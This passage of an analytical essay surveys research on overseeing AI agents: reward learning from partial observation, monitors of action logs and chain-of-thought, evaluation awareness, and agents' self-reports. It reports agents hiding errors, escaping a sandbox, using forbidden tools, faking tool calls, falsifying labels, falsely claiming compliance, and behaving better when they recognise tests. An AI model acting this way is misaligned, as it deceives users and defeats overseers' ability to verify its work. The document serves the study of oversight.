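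Advice can have the same problem as repairs. In "Political Correctness" (2001), the economist Stephen Morris considers an adviser who may share a policymaker's aims or be biased towards one answer. His example is a social scientist who has studied affirmative action and concluded that it doesn't work. If she reports this, the policymaker may take her for a racist and ignore her in future. Because she cares about later decisions, she may recommend the policy against her own evidence to keep her influence. If her reputation matters enough to her, her advice carries no information.

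The policymaker in Morris's model later learns the right answer, which helps, but the adviser's evidence is imperfect, so an honest mistake can still look like bias. A truck that reports problems would face the same difficulty. Suppose the long road is closed one day in five, and a tenth of operators always claim that it is closed so that they can use C. One true report raises the probability that an operator is dishonest from 10 to 36 per cent. If honest operators stop reporting closures to avoid this suspicion, the depot hears about them only from dishonest ones and learns to ignore every report. Inspecting the road solves this to the extent that the inspection is reliable, but it takes some of the effort that the reports should have saved.

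### Training on what reviewers can see

The mechanic and the adviser reason their way into bad behaviour, but an AI system can learn it without such reasoning if its developers train it on the judgements of people who see only part of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ordinary versions of that method assume that the people judging the system see everything it does.

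Write J for the average true value of what a policy does, and J_obs for the value that reviewers attribute to it from what they see. Reviewers can err in either direction. If E⁺ is the average amount by which they overestimate and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best one. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if reviewers overestimate it more than the best policy (higher E⁺) and it also looks better to them (higher J_obs), partly because of that overestimation. It shows *overjustification* if reviewers underestimate it less (lower E⁻) but its true performance is worse (lower J), so it corrects an unfairly low opinion by doing worse work.

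The paper's main theorem applies when each situation always produces the same observation. If training on such feedback favours a policy that isn't really the best, and wouldn't have favoured the best one, the trained policy must show at least one of these faults. This policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

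In one of their examples, an assistant can try to install software normally, try with a command that hides error messages, or not try at all. The reviewer sees only a log, and an empty log can mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. The table uses illustrative rewards that reproduce the estimation errors in their experiments: 6 for a working installation, −5 for a failure with an error message, −6 for a hidden failure, and 0 for no attempt.

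| Case | Value | Attempt, errors shown | Attempt, errors hidden | No attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works half the time; reviewer thinks an empty log 50% likely to hide a failure | true | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | as reviewed | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Works one time in ten; reviewer thinks it 90% likely | true | −3.9 | −4.8 | 0 |
| | as reviewed | −3.9 | −4.26 | −5.4 |

In the first case, training favours hiding the errors, and the reviewer overestimates the result by 1.5, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the assistant should leave the installation alone, but a distrustful reviewer would read the empty log as a cover-up. Training therefore favours overjustification, where the assistant attempts the installation even though it will probably fail, because the reviewer would see the failure. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

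By this definition, the truck on the ring overjustifies too. It gives up 0.2 to send two notices that do nothing for the delivery but correct the depot's low opinion of it. The notices are a waste if the true value counts only the delivery and the fuel, but worthwhile if it also counts the depot no longer having to post a guard at C every day. The definition is useful for detecting actions done for show, but only after somebody has decided how much reassurance is worth.

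As a remedy, Lang and colleagues tried training that accounts for what the reviewer believes when she sees each log. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had gone wrong, though they attributed one of those three results to luck. It failed in the remaining case, where a working installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant tried to hide errors. The feedback therefore gives only an average value for hiding and not hiding, and the system can wrongly learn that hiding errors is valuable, even if it has a perfect model of the reviewer.

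The remedy also requires the developers to know, for every log, how likely the reviewer thinks each possible course of events is. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead uses how strongly she believes that certain features, such as a hidden error, are present. Her judgement is then the sum of the values of these features, each weighted by the strength of her belief. This is more realistic for long tasks, but somebody still has to find out what she believes.

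Another approach is to add an observer that sees more of the agent's work. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI system, the monitor, to read the whole record of the agent's actions and point out deception. A third system checks that the record supports the accusation before the agent loses any reward. The agent stays honest if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by deceiving the evaluator. This is Spence's condition again, with a penalty in place of the cost of faking.

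The experiments used small language models. In one task, the agents had to answer questions by searching, but could also reach a forbidden tool that gave the answers. Training on results alone led them to use the tool almost every time. Adding a monitor that did not change during training made little difference for two of the three models. Li and colleagues report that such monitors caught simple deception until the agents found wording that got past them. When the monitor also kept learning, use of the tool fell to about zero and the agents answered more questions honestly.

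The guarantee depends on conditions that may be hard to meet elsewhere. The system that checks the accusations must not make errors large enough to reward a false accusation over a true one, and its errors came close to that limit with one of the three models. The monitor also has to see everything the agent did, but the depot has only two notices.

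## How far does the idea carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent usually leaves a much longer record than two notices, but the person who assigned the work may read only the last paragraph. Such an agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by using tools to read files, run commands and send messages. It uses the results to choose its next step. Some of these agents work for hours without supervision. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks with instructions to keep going until they had finished, and the median run contained 41 tool calls.

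| In the truck example | For a language-model agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm: no package through C | The scope of what the agent may do | Yes, if somebody has stated the scope |
| Observation: the notices | An action log, a final report or the agent's written reasoning | Yes, but the agent writes much of it |
| Observer: the depot manager | A person, or another model that acts as a monitor | Yes |
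| Matching plans: other trips with the same notices | Other courses of action with the same record | They exist, but nobody can list them |
| Cost: legs and notices | Time, computing and effort | Badly |
| Prior: how likely a breach seemed beforehand | How often this model breaks such rules | Only if tests resemble the real work |

### Stating the norm, the alternatives and the cost

The truck's norm fits in one sentence, but an agent's scope often comes from several sources that conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which the company first tried out internally. A user told it to post the results of a public benchmark only to Slack, a chat service. The benchmark came with instructions for participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the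 user's, and got out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) to do so.

Stating a norm more clearly can make an agent much more likely to keep to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute had the model work on simulated security problems. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Without the explicit rule, an observer would have to decide what the norm was before judging whether Astra had kept to it.

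Matching plans are easy to find for language-model agents. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, such as whether a policy lets the agent export some data. The export is the same in both tasks, so an observer who sees only the action can't tell whether it was allowed. But a planner can't search through all the matching plans as it could on the ring, because the agent can write any program or message.

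The cost test carries over least well. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for the weakness that let it out of the sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up. The assumption that no agent would go to so much trouble therefore held for the earlier models but not for this one. There is also no obvious common unit for an hour of computing and the risk of discovery.

The two plans may not reach the same goal. The truck could deliver its package with or without a breach, but in each of Lee and colleagues' 97 scenarios the agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule. Anything that pushes the agent to finish then works like the bribe offered to the truck's operator. Lee and colleagues found that, across 12 openly available models, pressing agents to finish raised the violation rate for rules in company documents from 32.2 to 43.6 per cent. When the user stated the same rules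 directly, the rate under pressure was 8.5 per cent.

An observer can run the same language model thousands of times and count how often it breaks the norm, whereas with a truck operator she has to guess from costs. The rates vary widely between models. In the runs with pressure and rules in documents, GLM 5.3 broke the rule 1.0 per cent of the time and gpt-oss-120b 89.7 per cent. Her prior therefore has to be specific to the model and the kind of situation.

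### Monitoring a whole run

OpenAI's long-running model took steps that each looked acceptable but added up to something nobody would have approved, as in the example of loading the truck and then driving into C. Many existing safeguards judged one action at a time.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reads the whole record of the run so far. If the agent seems to be getting round a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

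OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts were caught or missed, and the replayed model did not always attempt the same misbehaviour. The test therefore supports restoring limited access, as OpenAI did, but an observer can't use it to estimate how probable a breach is after a run without an alarm. OpenAI described the first version as deliberately conservative and later tuned it to interrupt less, so false suspicion causes practical problems here too.

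For Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, including by outside customers. The system card compares monitors that see only the agent's actions, only its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning generally did substantially better than those that saw only actions. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many highly destructive breaches. But an agent that does badly on a piece of safety research may take the same actions whether it failed on purpose or couldn't do better. These are matching plans that differ in the agent's reasons.

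### Readable reasoning and true reasoning

Reasoning that a monitor can read may still be false or incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes *monitorable* reasoning, which a monitor can use to determine whether the model is taking dangerous actions, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. The paper measures whether people can read the reasoning, and leaves faithfulness to other tests.

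Agents often write down what they are doing wrong. In 87 of 98 cases in Lee and colleagues' sample of violations of document rules, the agent had written out the rule before it acted. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that in 34 per cent of episodes in which coding agents cheated, the agent described its own approach in its reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. That share is a minimum, because some companies show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning.

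Such admissions help an observer find breaches. But if an agent could break a norm without admitting it in writing, the lack of an admission doesn't show that the agent complied.

That condition holds less well for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI also stresses that the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

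However, the system card also reports that, without any such instruction, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw everything also did worse, while those that saw only actions did better. The reasoning-only monitors did worse mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and sometimes empty. On a few tests, its reasoning was less informative even at equal length. The experimenters changed something in the task that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a plausible explanation that left out the change. They knew the explanation was incomplete only because they had made the change themselves, a check that an observer in ordinary use doesn't have.

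Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that rewarding a model for the wrong thing makes its reasoning harder to monitor. It lists other possible causes, including pressure from monitors during training and reasoning that leaks into the material being graded. Model design is a separate concern. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent set by its architecture, which other companies might extend until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a list of five conditions that monitoring needs, with an indicator for developers to publish on each, which could contribute to such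 a standard.

Action logs are better evidence only if the agent can't alter them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 7 per cent of transcripts contained faked tool calls. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their audit logs on a separate server and scoring breaches from what had changed there. Such a log is like the scale at C, while a final report is like a notice the truck chooses to send.

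### When the agent recognises a test

Developers test how often a model breaks its norms by putting it in situations where it could break them. If the model recognises the test, the result is weaker evidence about real use, because signs that it is being watched may change how it behaves.

Suppose an observer thinks a model equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful one never breaks the norm, and a careless one breaks it in 10 per cent of runs but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. (These numbers are invented.) After 20 tests without a breach, the probability that the model is careless depends on how often a careless model would recognise a test:

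| Tests a careless model recognises | Probability that the model is careless |
|---|---|
| none | 11% |
| half | 26% |
| 90% | 45% |
| all | 50% |

In the last row, the observer has learned nothing from the tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point more generally. If a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, no finite set of tests can determine whether it is aligned. Two models can behave the same way in every test and differently afterwards, just as two trips can match at B1.

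Current models do recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts, and the frontier models told tests from real use well above chance. Because this measures what models can do when asked, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separately counts how often they raise the possibility of a test unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation.

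Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates for Astra. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7 per cent at the lower of those settings. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that because the model recognised tests so often, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model for this reason.

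If a model recognises that it is being tested, that doesn't prove it behaved well for that reason. OpenAI also reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

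Leaving those tasks out is sensible but may not be enough. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a harmless feature, to their code more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Because they trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows only that the behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't detectably mention a test, not how often this happens in ordinary models.

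Safety training may itself make models more likely to recognise tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models against *scheming*, or covertly pursuing their own aims. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that covert behaviour fell while the models became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites supporting evidence from an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites work in which the size and even the direction of such effects varied between models. A breach in a test can also mislead an observer, because a model that thinks everything is simulated might take less care.

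*The Evaluation Differential* suggests that developers claim only what their evidence supports. They could say that an agent kept to its scope on certain tasks under certain conditions, and state how often it recognised that it was being tested. An overseer would like a stronger assurance, but could at least use this one to set a prior for whether the agent will keep to its norms.

### Training agents to report their own breaches

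An agent can also tell its user whether it broke a rule. Lee and colleagues looked at the final reports after 178 violations. In 60, the agent falsely claimed to have complied, and in 67 it disclosed the violation, sometimes with an excuse. Most of the others described the action without calling it a violation.

The reliability of a claim of compliance depends on the model. gpt-oss-120b falsely claimed compliance after 7 of 20 sampled violations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so after 2 of 13. In the runs with pressure and rules in documents, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule 89.7 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 14.4 per cent. If we apply the sampled rates to those runs and assume that both models always claim compliance when they comply, the probability of a breach given such a claim is 75 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and 2.5 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek figure would meet a bound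 of 3 per cent, but one more false claim among the 13 would raise it to 3.7 per cent.

Asking for permission also looks like good conduct, but Fayyazi and colleagues found agents that took a forbidden action and then asked permission as if they had not yet taken it. When the approver refused, the agent could falsely report that it had been unable to act. Of 1,081 violations in which the agent had seen the decisive fact, false reports followed 70 per cent of those with such a late request and 8 per cent of the rest. But one model, Muse Glimmer, gave false reports about 70 per cent of the time whether or not it had asked.

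Training can make admissions more common. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with one right and one wrong answer. They trained GPT-4.1 on the resulting 770 short conversations, in which the model gave the answer and then said truthfully whether it was correct. The training material contained no secret aims.

They then gave the model four longer tasks, each with a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly using only one expensive airline. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if the model admits every hidden objective and never admits one it doesn't have. The trained model scored 0.98, and the original scored 0 because it always denied having one. Further questions recovered between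 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

The observer learns nothing when the original model denies having a hidden objective, because it does so whether or not it has one. The trained model rarely denies a hidden objective that it has, so its denial is informative, like education in Spence's example. If half of all agents had hidden objectives, such a denial would lower the observer's estimate of the chance that an agent has one from 50 per cent to roughly 3 per cent.

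However, the model admitted to a hidden objective whether or not it had achieved it, so an observer still has to check what the agent did to know whether it broke a norm. The training also did not make the model pursue such objectives less. The hidden objective was written in the model's prompt, which gave it an exact text to confess. A model that had learned a bad habit in training might have nothing so definite to report.

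Fayyazi and colleagues had little success correcting reports after a breach. Giving an agent the true log before it wrote its report lowered false reports after late requests only from 80 to 71 per cent, so missing information wasn't the main problem. They had more success preventing breaches, using a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) to estimate whether the next action was unauthorised. When the classifier flagged an action, the system first steered the agent towards a different one. If the classifier raised a second flag, the system itself asked an approver before the agent could act. Across three model families, violations followed by a false report fell from 10 to 1 per cent.

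The agent doesn't write its activations the way it writes a report, so they are harder to falsify. But just before an action, a monitor that read the written reasoning did about as well as the classifier that read the activations, or slightly better. The classifier did better when the experimenters pressed agents to leave permissions out of their reasoning.

### An acceptability bound for these agents

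None of these studies applies the acceptability bound or the cost gap to a language-model agent. The classifier comes closest because it has a threshold, but Fayyazi and colleagues set that threshold to flag about 10 per cent of authorised actions. This fixes the false-alarm rate but not the probability of a breach when the classifier flags nothing.

We can calculate that probability if we know how common breaches are. Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of unauthorised actions and 10 per cent of authorised ones, which is in the range they report. If 13 per cent of the sensitive actions an agent proposes are unauthorised, an unflagged one has a 1.6 per cent chance of being unauthorised. For a second agent, half of whose proposed sensitive actions are unauthorised, the chance is 10 per cent. If ε is 0.03, the classifier is good enough for the first agent but not the second. A run with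 many sensitive actions would need a stricter bound on each one.

Most of this work also leaves the monitor to work out whether the agent complied, whereas Grastien and colleagues make the agent responsible for showing it. A language-model agent could sometimes leave a clearer record without calculating any costs. In one case in the system card, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra took the service's secret credential and used it to read messages. The user had not clearly permitted that, and in a log it would look much like snooping. If Astra had asked first, and the system had recorded the request and the answer before the credential was used, an observer could have told permitted use from snooping. The order of the entries would matter, as it does with the notices from B2 and B3.
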